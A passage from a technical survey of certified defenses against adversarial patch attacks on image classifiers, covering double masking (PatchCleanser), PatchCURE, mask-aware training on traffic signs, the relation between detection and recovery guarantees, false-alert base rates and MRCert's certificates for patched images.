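The guarantee is weaker than ordinary recovery, since the attacker may still put a toxic herb or a counterfeit product at the top of the list. It is useful only where someone looks at the whole list before acting, so it doesn't help a car that has to act on a single label. Zhou and colleagues note that double masking can't give certificates of this kind, because its proof requires every masked prediction to be correct.

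### Double masking

PatchCleanser keeps most of the image visible in every prediction. By default, it uses the same six-by-six grid of 36 masks as the detectors in the HiCert comparison. At least one mask hides the patch completely, but it is difficult to identify which one. On an attacked image, most masks leave the patch visible, so the majority prediction may well be wrong.

The defense uses this rule:

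1. **Agreement.** Make a prediction with each mask in turn. If all of them give the same label, return it.
2. **Minority.** Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common label. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and predict again. If all these two-mask predictions give the same label as the first mask alone, return that label.
3. **Majority.** If no minority prediction passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

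Suppose a model classifies a patched stop sign as "speed limit 80" under 34 masks, "stop" under one mask that hides the patch, and "give way" under one that hides only half of it. The defense tests the two minority predictions. The "stop" mask already hides the patch, so a second mask only hides another part of a clean image. If the model can still recognize the sign, all 36 predictions are "stop", and the defense returns that label. The "give way" mask leaves half the patch visible. When one of the second masks hides that half, the model predicts "stop", so the predictions disagree and the defense rejects "give way".

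### Why two-mask correctness is enough

A clean image has two-mask correctness if the model gives the true label y under every pair of masks in the set. A pair may consist of the same mask twice, so the condition includes all the one-mask predictions. Xiang and colleagues proved that the defense then returns y for every patched version of the image.

Let M be a mask that hides the whole patch. Whenever M is one of the masks in use, the model receives exactly the same input as it would for the clean image, so its prediction is y. This leaves three ways in which the defense could return a label:

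- **By agreement.** All one-mask predictions are the same. The prediction under M is y, so the shared label is y.
- **By a minority prediction.** Some mask m gave a label c, and every second mask confirmed it. M was one of those second masks, and the prediction under m and M together is y. Therefore c = y.
- **By majority.** No minority prediction passed the test. Suppose the majority label were wrong. The prediction under M is y, so M would be in the minority. Every two-mask prediction that includes M is also y, so M would have passed the test and the defense would have returned y in step 2. This is a contradiction, so the majority label is y.

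As with Minority Reports, the proof does not depend on how the classifier works. To certify an image, a developer has to test every pair of masks, and the image is not certified if any prediction is wrong. With 36 masks, this takes 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 predictions for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks, or 666 in total.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

PatchCleanser, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, achieved 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy for recovery against a 2% patch. It used a vision transformer that scored 84.8% without a defense, so the defense lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier recovery defense in the comparison.

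Double masking keeps clean accuracy high because disagreement between masked predictions usually doesn't change the output. If 30 masks lead to "stop" on a clean sign and six lead to "give way", the defense still returns "stop" unless one of the six wrong predictions stays the same under every second mask. Voting on strips lacks this advantage because each prediction relies on a small part of the image.

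The base model had a large effect on certified accuracy. A ResNet-50 variant reached 81.6% clean accuracy, 2.3 points below the transformer, but certified 53.0% of images, 9.1 points below. On the easier datasets, the transformer version certified 96.4% of ImageNette images against a 2% patch and 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against a 2.4% patch.

Certified accuracy fell gradually as the patch grew, from 46.1% for a 64×64 patch to 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image, while clean accuracy stayed above 80%. Two separate patches are harder to handle than one large one. With two patches, the defender needs every combination of two masks in the first round, and a certificate requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

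### PatchCURE and the cost of computing

PatchCleanser runs the full model at least 36 times per image, and more often when predictions disagree. An attacker can therefore slow it down by causing disagreements, up to a limit of 666 different predictions per image. Using fewer, larger masks saves time. At the fastest setting that Xiang and colleagues report for the transformer, the time per image fell from 672 to 79 milliseconds, clean accuracy from 83.8% to 82.7%, and certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. This setting apparently uses four masks, each 128 pixels wide, so two masks can hide more than 60% of the image.

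Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, looked for a better compromise. They observed that strong recovery defenses typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, while the fast ones, such as PatchGuard, lose 30 points or more of certified and clean accuracy. PatchCURE combines the two approaches by splitting the model into an early and a late part:

1. Run the early layers once, with small receptive fields, to get a feature map in which the patch can affect only one block of cells.
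2. Apply double masking to this feature map instead of the image.
3. For each masked version, run only the late layers, which can combine information from the whole image.

The team limited receptive fields in a transformer by restricting attention in the early layers to small groups of blocks. If each group is one column of the 14×14 grid, it covers a strip 16 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of the 14 columns. The late layers then reconnect the columns, which voting on strips does not do.

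The position of the split controls the trade-off. ViT-B has 12 attention layers, so if nine of them are in the early part, each masked prediction repeats only the last three. With all 12 in the early part, the masked predictions add almost no computation, and the defense runs about as fast as an undefended model. Xiang and colleagues report that the fastest versions certified over 18 points more of ImageNet than earlier fast defenses. PatchGuard had certified 26.0%, which suggests that the fastest versions certified at least 44%.

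PatchCURE with no early layers is identical to PatchCleanser, and this is its most robust setting. PatchCURE therefore greatly reduced the computation needed for recovery but did not raise the highest certified accuracy achievable with unlimited computation.

### Training under masks

Better training can raise certified accuracy without changing the defense. Two-mask correctness depends entirely on how well the base model classifies images with parts missing, and Xiang and colleagues had already trained their models further with Cutout, a method that blanks out random squares in the training images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that a 2023 method called Greedy Cutout improved PatchCleanser on natural photographs. Their own study shows that the defense can perform badly without such training.

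PatchCleanser was tested on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset with two networks, a small convolutional network for 32×32 images and a ResNet-50 for 128×128 images. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, and the defense used 36 masks. When the networks had only ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs for the small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50, although both networks labelled about 98% or more of the clean signs correctly without a defense.

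The team traced the failure to the middle of the sign. The small network's error was about 3% when a single mask covered the edge of the image, but rose to between 50% and 59% under the four masks over the centre. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test had a certificate. Huang had encountered the same problem with detection on this dataset.

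Saxena's team then trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of the defense's own masks. Half the time, the first mask came from the 16 positions nearest the centre, so that training included more of the hardest cases. The defense and the certificate check stayed the same, and so did the guarantee, because the proof holds for any classifier.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy (recovery) | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended |
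|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with mask pairs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with mask pairs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

For ResNet-50, the training raised certified accuracy by 55.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The resulting certified accuracy is twice what Zhou and colleagues got from voting on the same dataset at the same relative patch size, although their base model and test images were different.

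With ordinary training, accuracy under attack was slightly lower with the defense than without it, because the networks misread so many masked signs. The attack was fairly weak, though, because it placed one patch at a random position on each image, improved it over 100 steps and targeted only the undefended network. An attacker who took the defense into account could presumably lower the 85.7%, but never below the 60.0% that have certificates.

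The study used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network only once per method. Sampling that few images could by itself shift the certified figures by about two points either way, which is small next to gains of more than 50 points. A bigger limitation is that the "original" PatchCleanser in this test had no training on covered images, not even Cutout, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training with the defense's own mask pairs and how much any similar training would have achieved.

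Training cannot help when two masks together hide everything that distinguishes one sign from another. Speed limit signs would best test how close the method comes to that limit, but Saxena's team does not report how many of them gained certificates.

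## Why recovery certifies fewer images than detection, and by how much

Recovery is the stronger guarantee, so fewer images should qualify for it. Most published figures don't show how many fewer, because the base model tends to differ along with the guarantee. Double masking and one-mask agreement can be compared more cleanly because both can use the same base model and the same 36 masks.

### One mask or two

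Let x_M be the clean image with mask M applied, and x_MN the image with both M and N applied. As before, f is the base model and y the true label. The conditions for a certificate are:

- **Detection:** f(x_M) = y for every mask M.
- **Recovery:** f(x_MN) = y for every pair of masks M and N.

With 36 masks, detection requires 36 correct predictions and recovery requires 666. For a 32×32 patch, each mask hides 8% of the image, so a pair can hide up to 16%.

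Every image that meets the recovery condition also meets the detection condition:

1. The recovery condition includes the pairs in which M and N are the same mask.
2. Blanking out the same pixels twice has the same effect as doing it once, so x_MM = x_M.
3. Therefore f(x_M) = f(x_MM) = y for every mask M, which is the detection condition.

The proof assumes that the detector uses only labels, as one-mask agreement does. PatchGuard++ also requires each masked prediction to have confidence above τ, so it can fail to certify detection for an image that passes all 666 tests.

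The proof applies to certificates, not strictly to certified accuracy. If every masked prediction is correct but the prediction on the full image is wrong, double masking returns the right label, while the detector raises an alert on the clean image. Such an image could count towards certified accuracy for recovery but not for detection. This hardly matters in practice, since such images were extremely rare in the HiCert test.

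### A sign that passes one test and fails the other

A hypothetical image has one row of four cells. The base model adds the cell values and outputs "stop" if the sum is positive and "speed limit 80" if it is negative. The patch and the masks are each one cell wide. A stop sign has the values 3, 3, −1, −1, and a speed limit sign has −3, −3, −1, −1. The attacker changes the first cell of the stop sign to −3.

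| Masked cells | Stop sign, clean | Stop sign, patched | Speed limit sign, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | stop (4) | limit (−2) | limit (−8) |
| 1 | stop (1) | stop (1) | limit (−5) |
| 2 | stop (1) | limit (−5) | limit (−5) |
| 3 | stop (5) | limit (−1) | limit (−7) |
| 4 | stop (5) | limit (−1) | limit (−7) |
| 1 and 2 | limit (−2) | limit (−2) | limit (−2) |

The clean stop sign has a detection certificate because all four one-mask predictions are "stop". It has no recovery certificate, because masking cells 1 and 2 hides everything that supports "stop".

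On the patched sign, the prediction under mask 1 is "stop", which disagrees with the others, so the detector raises an alert. Double masking tests this minority prediction by adding a second mask. With cells 1 and 2 masked, the prediction changes to "speed limit 80", so the defense rejects "stop" and returns the majority label, and the attack succeeds.

No recovery rule could protect both signs. An attacker who changes the second cell of the speed limit sign to 3 gets −3, 3, −1, −1, which is the same image as the patched stop sign. A recovery defense has to return one label for this image, and that label is wrong for at least one of the two originals. A detector can raise an alert instead, which is acceptable in both cases.

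If two clean images with different labels differ only inside two patch regions, at most one of them can have a recovery certificate, because copying one region from the second image into the first produces an image that is one patch away from both. Two images cause the equivalent problem for detection only if a single patch can turn one into the other.

### Detecting two patches

Suppose the attacker may use two patches. A pair of masks from the original set can hide both, with one mask over each patch. If a detector treats every pair as a single mask, one-mask agreement requires f(x_MN) = y for all pairs, which is also the condition for recovery from one patch. With the same model and masks, an image is therefore certified for recovery from one patch exactly when it is certified for detection of two patches of that size.

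Xiang and colleagues state that recovery from K patches requires correct predictions under all combinations of 2K masks, whereas detection requires them only under all combinations of K masks. The prediction counts below are based on a set of 36 masks.

| Masks applied together | Predictions to check | Detects | Recovers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | one patch | none |
| 2 | 666 | two patches | one patch |
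| 4 | 66,711 | four patches | two patches |

PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images for recovery from one 32×32 patch. A detector using pairs of PatchCleanser's masks could therefore certify the same images against two such patches. *ViP* certified 33.3% against two patches with MAE, using a single mask that hides 51% of the image. The base models differ, but MAE should tolerate missing blocks at least as well as PatchCleanser's transformer, so the smaller masks probably explain most of the difference. Using the smaller masks requires more computation, with 666 predictions per image instead of 196.

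The two uses of the condition also differ in running time. A detector for two patches has to check all 666 predictions before it can return a label without an alert. Double masking can stop after the first 36 if they all agree, as they usually do on clean images.

Certified accuracy drops quickly as the number of masks rises. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) compares PatchCURE, which needs correct predictions under two masks, with a condition that needs them under four. PatchCURE would need this four-mask condition to recover from two patches. On the same base model, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch, while the four-mask condition held for 15.6%. Against a 16-pixel patch, the figures were 63.5% and 38.7%.

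### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a more general link between detection and recovery. For any distance between images that is a metric, anyone with a robust detector can build an equally robust classifier for attacks half as large. The crucial property of a metric is the triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to w plus the distance from w to z.

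Tramèr calls a detector robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, returns either the true label or an alert. An alert on x itself counts as an error, which excludes detectors that always raise one. The new classifier handles an incoming image w as follows:

1. Run the detector on w. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it raises an alert, search all images within ε/2 of w for one that raises no alert, and return its label.
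3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and w is within ε/2 of x. If the detector gives w a label, the label is correct, because w is within ε of x. If the detector raises an alert on w, the search will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of w and the detector raises no alert on x. The search may find a different image v first, but by the triangle inequality v is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

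The classifier is explicit but impractical, because step 2 requires an intractable search over a neural network's inputs. The reduction does not reduce clean accuracy, because the classifier returns the detector's prediction whenever there is no alert.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that raises an alert whenever some image within ε/2 of the input gets a different label. The proof uses a point halfway between the clean and attacked images. Such a point exists for the usual distances but not for every metric, although the theorem is stated for all metrics. If alerts count as errors, this detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy under attack at ε/2, because every other clean image gets either an alert or a wrong label. Similarly, the certified accuracy of one-mask agreement equals its alert-free clean accuracy.

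The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the robustness claimed for 14 published detectors against attacks that change all pixels slightly. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, the 75% robust accuracy claimed for one CIFAR-10 detector at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

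Certified defenses matched the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 of 255 levels, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8 levels. The classifier reached 33% at 8 levels, so detection was only four points ahead for attacks of equal size.

### Why the theorem does not directly cover patches

Tramèr states that his result does not apply to patches, because patch size is not a metric. If one patch in the top left corner turns x into w, and another in the bottom right corner turns w into z, then x and z differ in opposite corners, and a single patch covering both differences would have to be as large as the image. Patch size therefore violates the triangle inequality, so a detector for 32×32 patches does not automatically give a classifier for 16×16 patches.

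Counting patches of a fixed size avoids this problem. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of patches that can turn one into the other. In the example, the distance is 1 from x to w, 1 from w to z, and 2 from x to z. This distance always satisfies the triangle inequality, because the patches used in two successive steps together cover every difference between the first image and the last.

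With this distance and ε = 2, Tramèr's proof shows that a detector for two patches yields a classifier that recovers from one. The converse requires an image halfway between the original and the attacked image, which one can get by undoing one of the two patches. Double masking thus fits the theorem but replaces the proof's intractable search with at most 666 predictions.

Because the theorem relates attacks that differ in size by a factor of two, it does not imply that detecting one patch is as hard as recovering from one. Certified accuracy can still differ greatly between the two tasks.

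### Head-to-head measurements

Three published pairs of results allow a reasonably close comparison. All use a patch covering 2% of the image, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10. For PatchGuard++, the table gives results at the threshold where its clean accuracy is closest to PatchGuard's without being clearly below it.

| Detection and recovery defense | Dataset | Detection, clean | Detection, certified | Recovery, clean | Recovery, certified |
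|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ and PatchGuard | ImageNet | 56.1% | 45.4% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard++ and PatchGuard | ImageNette | 96.1% | 91.8% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| PatchGuard++ and PatchGuard | CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| ViP with masks and ViP with votes | ImageNet | 83.7%, ignoring alerts | 74.6% | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| Minority Reports and PatchCleanser | ImageNet | about 84% | about 60% | about 84% | about 60% |

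PatchGuard++ detects attacks and PatchGuard recovers the correct label, but both slide a window over BagNet's feature map. Xiang and Mittal counted an alert on a clean image as an error, so the two clean accuracies are comparable. On ImageNet, PatchGuard++ certified 19.4 percentage points more images than PatchGuard. Part of this difference comes from the base models, since PatchGuard++ used BagNet-33 and PatchGuard used BagNet-17, which is 6.5 points less accurate without a defense. The base models don't explain all of it, because PatchGuard++ certified 72% of the images that its base model labels correctly, compared with 46% for PatchGuard.

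The ImageNette row avoids this problem because both defenses use BagNet-33. Their clean accuracy is nearly equal, and detection still leads by 5.8 points. The main remaining difference is that the true label must survive losing one window of evidence in PatchGuard++ and two in PatchGuard. The same doubling appears in voting, which requires a lead of more than 2Δ votes.

ViP uses masks for detection and votes for recovery. Both versions use the same size of MAE on ImageNet, but detection certifies 33.2 points more. Much of this gap comes from the recovery method. The voting version classifies narrow strips, after 60 rounds of further training on them, whereas the detector classifies nearly the whole image and needs no further training.

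PatchCleanser, which uses double masking and a transformer of similar accuracy, certified 62.1% of images, about 21 points more than voting and about 12 points fewer than the detector. So perhaps a third of the gap between detection and recovery comes from recovery's stronger guarantee and the rest from voting. This estimate is uncertain because PatchCleanser's transformer was not MAE and had further training on covered images.

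The gap in clean accuracy is also smaller than it looks, because the detector's 83.7% is calculated without counting alerts as errors. When they are counted, its clean accuracy is 74.6%, 3.8 points above that of the voting version.

Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same vision transformer and set of masks, which makes this the best-controlled comparison on ImageNet. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images for detection, 12 points more than PatchCleanser certified for recovery. But when both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%. Xiang and colleagues caution that the certified figures are "not directly comparable", because the guarantees differ.

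### Detection's lead depends on alerts

The equal result is consistent with the proof that every image certified for recovery is also certified for detection, because the detector in this comparison has an adjustable balance between alerts and certificates. The undefended transformer labels 84.8% of clean images correctly, so to keep 84% clean accuracy, the detector can raise false alerts on only about 1% of all images. It therefore has to ignore weak evidence, and it loses certificates on images whose masked predictions are correct but not confident enough.

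The detector reaches 74.3% only by raising more alerts, and at that setting it probably behaves almost like one-mask agreement. If so, ImageNet images divide roughly as follows, with shares calculated from the published accuracies.

| Clean images | Share | Detector | Double masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under every pair of masks | 62% | certificate, no alert | certificate |
| Correct under every single mask, but not every pair | 12% | certificate, no alert | correct label, no certificate |
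| Correct unmasked, but wrong under some single mask | 11% | false alert | usually the correct label, no certificate |
| Wrong unmasked | 15% | usually an alert or a wrong label | usually a wrong label |

Detection is better for the 12% of images in the second row, which double masking labels correctly but can't certify, while recovery is better for the 11% in the third row. The detector raises alerts on those 11% instead of labeling them, whereas double masking labels about nine in ten of them correctly, judging by its clean accuracy of 83.9%. In this comparison, detection certifies more images than recovery only if it is allowed to raise alerts on about as many additional clean images.

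The drop in certified images from detection to recovery is surprisingly small, given that recovery requires 18.5 times as many correct predictions. About 88% of the images that the transformer labels correctly seem to pass all 36 one-mask tests. If errors under different masks were independent, only about 9% would pass all 666 tests required for recovery. In fact, 73% do, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of difficult images.

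Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy for recovery generally rises with the size of the object, since masks or patches can hide small objects completely. It also varies by class. PatchCleanser certified every test image of a hamster or an African hunting dog, but only 4% of images of a screen or an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. The Appenzeller result may be due to ImageNet having classes for several similar breeds.

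### How the base model changes the gap

If masking parts of an image never changed a base model's answer, detection and recovery would both certify every image the model labels correctly. The gap between them should therefore shrink as models get better at classifying masked images.

Certified accuracy for detection can't exceed the base model's clean accuracy, which limits its lead over recovery. PatchCleanser's transformer labels 99.8% of ImageNette images correctly and certifies 96.4% for recovery, so a detector built on the same model could lead by at most 3.4 points. The limit is 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.7 on ImageNet, where detection's measured lead was about 12.

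Training on covered images seems to help recovery more than detection. On CIFAR-10, it raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 77.5% to 89.1% with a transformer and from 39.4% to 78.8% with ResNet. In Huang's tests of detection, similar training added only 2.7 points with a transformer and 18.3 with ResNet-50. The gap between detection and recovery therefore fell from 12.6 to 3.7 points for transformers and from 29.1 to 8.0 for ResNets. The exact differences mean little because the patch sizes, masks and training methods differed, but the direction is plausible, since a model that often misclassifies images with one mask will misclassify more with two.

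### Comparisons that mislead

Some comparisons understate the gap in certified accuracy between detection and recovery, and others overstate it. PatchGuard++ certified at most 45.4% of ImageNet images for detection, while PatchCleanser certified 62.1% for recovery. Although recovery is harder, PatchGuard++ scored lower because it relied on the much weaker BagNet.

The original PatchGuard++ results list detection and recovery defenses under the same heading, "robust", and report a gain of more than 13 points on ImageNet over all earlier defenses. Part of this gain comes from detection's weaker guarantee and part from the larger BagNet.

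Changing the base model can affect certified accuracy almost as much as changing the guarantee. For example, PatchCleanser gained 9.1 points from a transformer. In *ViP*, a larger version of MAE raised certified accuracy for voting by 5.8 points.

*ViP* also compares its detector with PatchGuard++, listing clean accuracies of 83.7% for its own detector and 61.6% for PatchGuard++, but only the second figure counts alerts as errors. Counting them as errors for both reduces the lead from 22 points to 13. For recovery, *ViP* compares itself only with defenses that don't need to know the patch size in advance, which excludes PatchCleanser, whose certified accuracy is much higher. It doesn't apply this restriction to detection, where its own detector needs to know the patch size.

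Tramèr encourages developers of detectors to report a figure that counts an image as a success only if it is classified correctly, raises no alert when clean, and is safe against every allowed attack. This figure is easier to compare with certified accuracy for recovery. It equals the certified accuracy reported for *ViP* (74.6%) and PatchGuard++ (45.4%), but in HiCert's test results it is much lower than certified accuracy.

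## What an alert or a certificate tells the operator

The figures so far come from test sets, where the researcher knows which images are clean and what each one shows. An operator knows neither, and has to decide what to do when the defense returns a label and perhaps an alert.

### Alerts that an attacker provokes

A detection certificate leaves the attacker two outcomes, the correct label or an alert. An attacker who can't get a wrong label past the detector may settle for causing an alert, which seems to be easy. Under one-mask agreement, any patch that changes the base model's label on a certified image causes an alert, so an ordinary attack on the base model is enough. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32×32 patches to test their recovery defense MRCert, the undefended model misclassified every patched image. A detector around the same model would have raised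 an alert on each of those images that had a detection certificate.

Xiang and colleagues consider detection the weaker guarantee, especially for driverless cars, because an attacker can provoke alerts. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 certified defenses, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues repeat the objection for all detectors that check whether masked predictions agree.

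Advocates of detection reply that some systems have a safe fallback. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a system that sends images without an alert to normal processing and images with an alert to a slower, more careful procedure.

Which side is right depends on what harm or delay the fallback causes, and to whom. At a staffed checkpoint, a smuggler who causes an alert by putting a sticker on a bag gets the bag searched, which is the opposite of what the smuggler wanted. Someone could still put stickers on other people's bags to cause queues, but the staff would probably notice before long. The objection applies fully to road signs, because a sticker on a sign affects every car that passes, and a driverless car that brakes at each alert may cause an accident.

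A second source of information could help when certification fails for the camera image. Xiang and colleagues ask in their survey whether a vehicle could then use depth measurements, but leave the question open. Depth measurements can reveal an obstacle, but they can't distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 80. For speed-limit signs, a map with stored limits seems more promising.

Switching to recovery does not fully solve the driverless car's problem either. PatchCleanser certifies recovery for 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. On the rest, an attack may produce a wrong label, and the defense raises no alert. The car's designer therefore has to choose between a system that attackers can often interrupt and one that they can sometimes mislead unnoticed.

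### How many alerts are real

Most alerts will be false if attacks are rare. In the HiCert test on ImageNet, one-mask agreement raised an alert on 24.1% of clean images. At that rate, a system that receives 10,000 images, 10 of them with a patch, would raise about 2,408 false alerts. Even if it also caught every patch, only about one alert in 242 would be real.

The table repeats the calculation for the other two detectors in that test. The counts of guaranteed detections are based on the assumption that the 10 patched images are certified at the same rate as the test images.

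| Detector | Clean images with an alert | False alerts | Guaranteed detections, out of 10 | Real alerts, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 8.0% | 799 | about 6 | 1 in 81 |
| One-mask agreement | 24.1% | 2,408 | about 7 | 1 in 242 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 56.6% | 5,654 | about 9 | 1 in 566 |

Moving from one-mask agreement to HiCert guarantees two or three more detections but adds about 3,250 false alerts. Moving to PatchGuard++ removes about 1,600 false alerts and loses less than one guaranteed detection on average. At this base rate, PatchGuard++ looks like the better choice unless a missed attack is extremely harmful. But an attacker who can choose which objects to patch may do better than these averages by picking ones that are unlikely to have a certificate.

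For half of the alerts to be real, the share of images carrying a patch would have to be about 19% for one-mask agreement, 7% for PatchGuard++ and 36% for HiCert. Even a detector with a false-alert rate of 1% would raise 100 false alerts for at most 10 real ones.

Results on road signs are similar to those on ImageNet, which is a harder dataset. With the same type of base model, one-mask agreement labelled 97.5% of the GTSRB signs correctly and certified 74.3%. The difference, 23.2% of all clean signs, consists of correctly labelled signs that raised a false alert.

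About 1,090 of the 2,408 false alerts from one-mask agreement are still useful, because they fall on images that the base model labels wrongly, and a person who checks them will correct a mistake. About 660 clean images get a wrong label and no alert, while roughly three patched images have no certificate and might also pass without an alert. Those three may well matter more than the 660, however, because an attacker chooses the wrong label to suit some purpose.

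Whether 2,408 false alerts are too many depends on what the detector replaces. Zhou and colleagues imagine a checkpoint where staff give less scrutiny to people and items that raise no alert. If staff currently look at all 10,000 images for 30 seconds each, they need 83 hours. Looking only at the images with alerts would take 20 hours with one-mask agreement and 47 hours with HiCert. For a car that currently drives without interruptions, all 2,408 alerts are new interruptions. The estimated hours for human review also don't account for inspectors presumably looking less carefully once they find no patch in 241 out of 242 cases.

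Another possible remedy is to take several photographs of the same object and act only if three in a row raise an alert. If the photographs were independent, the rate of false alerts under one-mask agreement would fall from 24.1% to 1.4%, or about 140 false alerts in the example. But an attacker could then succeed with only one photograph that has a wrong label and no alert, so the guarantee would require certificates for all three. Under the same assumption of independence, the certified share would fall from 69.3% to 33%. Photographs of one object are not independent, because a small object or one from an easily confused class stays difficult from one frame to the next, so both rates would fall less than this.

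An operator can do such calculations only if the developer publishes the alert rate. The survey calls the clean accuracy reported for ViP and two other defenses "flawed" because it does not count false alerts as errors.

### Why ordinary certificates do not cover incoming images

Ordinary recovery certificates start from a clean image and its true label. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee anything about individual images in the wild. The operator, however, has a single image that may already carry a patch, and does not have its true label.

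In 2023, Maksym Yatsura and colleagues proposed a certificate for this situation. If a patch turns the clean image x into the incoming image z, a patch in the same place can turn z back into x, because a patch may contain any pixels, including the original ones. The unknown x is therefore in A(z). If the defense provably returns the same label for every image in A(z), it also returns that label for x, and the proof requires only z, which the operator has.

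Double masking cannot provide this certificate when it would be most useful. Without the true label, the natural condition is that the prediction under every pair of masks equals the base model's own prediction f(z) on the full image. Zhou and colleagues prove that this fails for every patch that changes the base model's label on a certified image:

1. Some mask M hides the whole patch, so z and x are identical once M is in place.
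2. The clean image x has a certificate, so its prediction under M is f(x).
3. The prediction for z under M is therefore also f(x). The patch changed the label, so f(x) differs from f(z), and the condition fails.

PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for z, but nothing distinguishes this label from an incorrect one. Using more masks does not help as long as every prediction must match f(z), because M is always among the masks.

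Voting on strips doesn't have this problem, since its certificate depends only on the image's own vote counts. But the requirement for certifying a patched image is very strict. A patch can reduce the winning label's lead by 2Δ votes, and the patched image still needs a lead of more than 2Δ to get a certificate, so the clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, that is a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224, at least by the simple way of counting.

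### How MRCert certifies a patched image

MRCert keeps the masks but applies different tests to clean and patched images. The defense doesn't know which kind it has received, so it tries the tests in order:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks equal the full prediction, return that label. The image is probably clean, or its patch has no effect.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added. Return that prediction. The mask has probably hidden the only patch.
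3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return it. The image probably carries two patches.
4. If nothing passes, return the full prediction.

The defense has to prepare for two patches, even though the attacker has only one, because the certificate for z must cover every image in A(z). If z already carries a patch, some of those images carry a second one somewhere else.

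A label from step 1 is certified if the prediction under every set of three masks also equals the full prediction. A label from step 2 is certified if there is a mask M whose prediction, c, stays the same when any three more masks are added to M.

To see why the four-mask condition is enough, take any image z′ in A(z), and let N be a mask that hides the region where z′ and z differ. With M and N in place, the model receives the same input for both images. The prediction is therefore c, and it stays c when up to two more masks are added. This determines the label of z′ at every step:

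- If step 1 returns the label, all pairs of masks agree with it. M and N are one of these pairs, so the label is c.
- If step 2 returns the prediction under some mask K, adding M and N did not change it. The prediction under K, M and N is c, so the label is c.
- If step 3 returns the prediction under two masks, adding M and N did not change that one either, so the label is again c.
- Step 4 never applies, because M and N themselves pass the test in step 3. If M and N are the same mask, it passes the test in step 2.

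The defense thus returns c for every image in A(z), including the clean original.

Developers can also work out in advance how often patched images will get such certificates. If a clean image gets the correct label under every combination of four masks, every patched version of it gets the correct label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified.

### What MRCert achieves on ImageNet

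Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with a voting defense and with PatchCURE, the faster version of double masking. All three used vision transformers. In the table, certified accuracy is for recovery, and the last column gives the share of images that are both round-trip certified and labelled correctly.

| Patch | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
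| 16×16 | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32×32 | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert loses almost no clean accuracy compared with PatchCURE, but its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower for the smaller patch and 13.9 points lower for the larger one. Certified accuracy falls because a clean image has to pass with three masks instead of two, and it falls further for the larger patch because the masks hide more of the image. A useful share of images have certificates after an attack only with the smaller patch. For patches of 48×48 pixels or more, that share is zero, because MRCert's four-mask condition is the same as PatchCURE's two-patch condition, which no image met at that size. On the easier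 ImageNette, the share is 87.4% for 16-pixel patches and 66.7% for 32-pixel patches.

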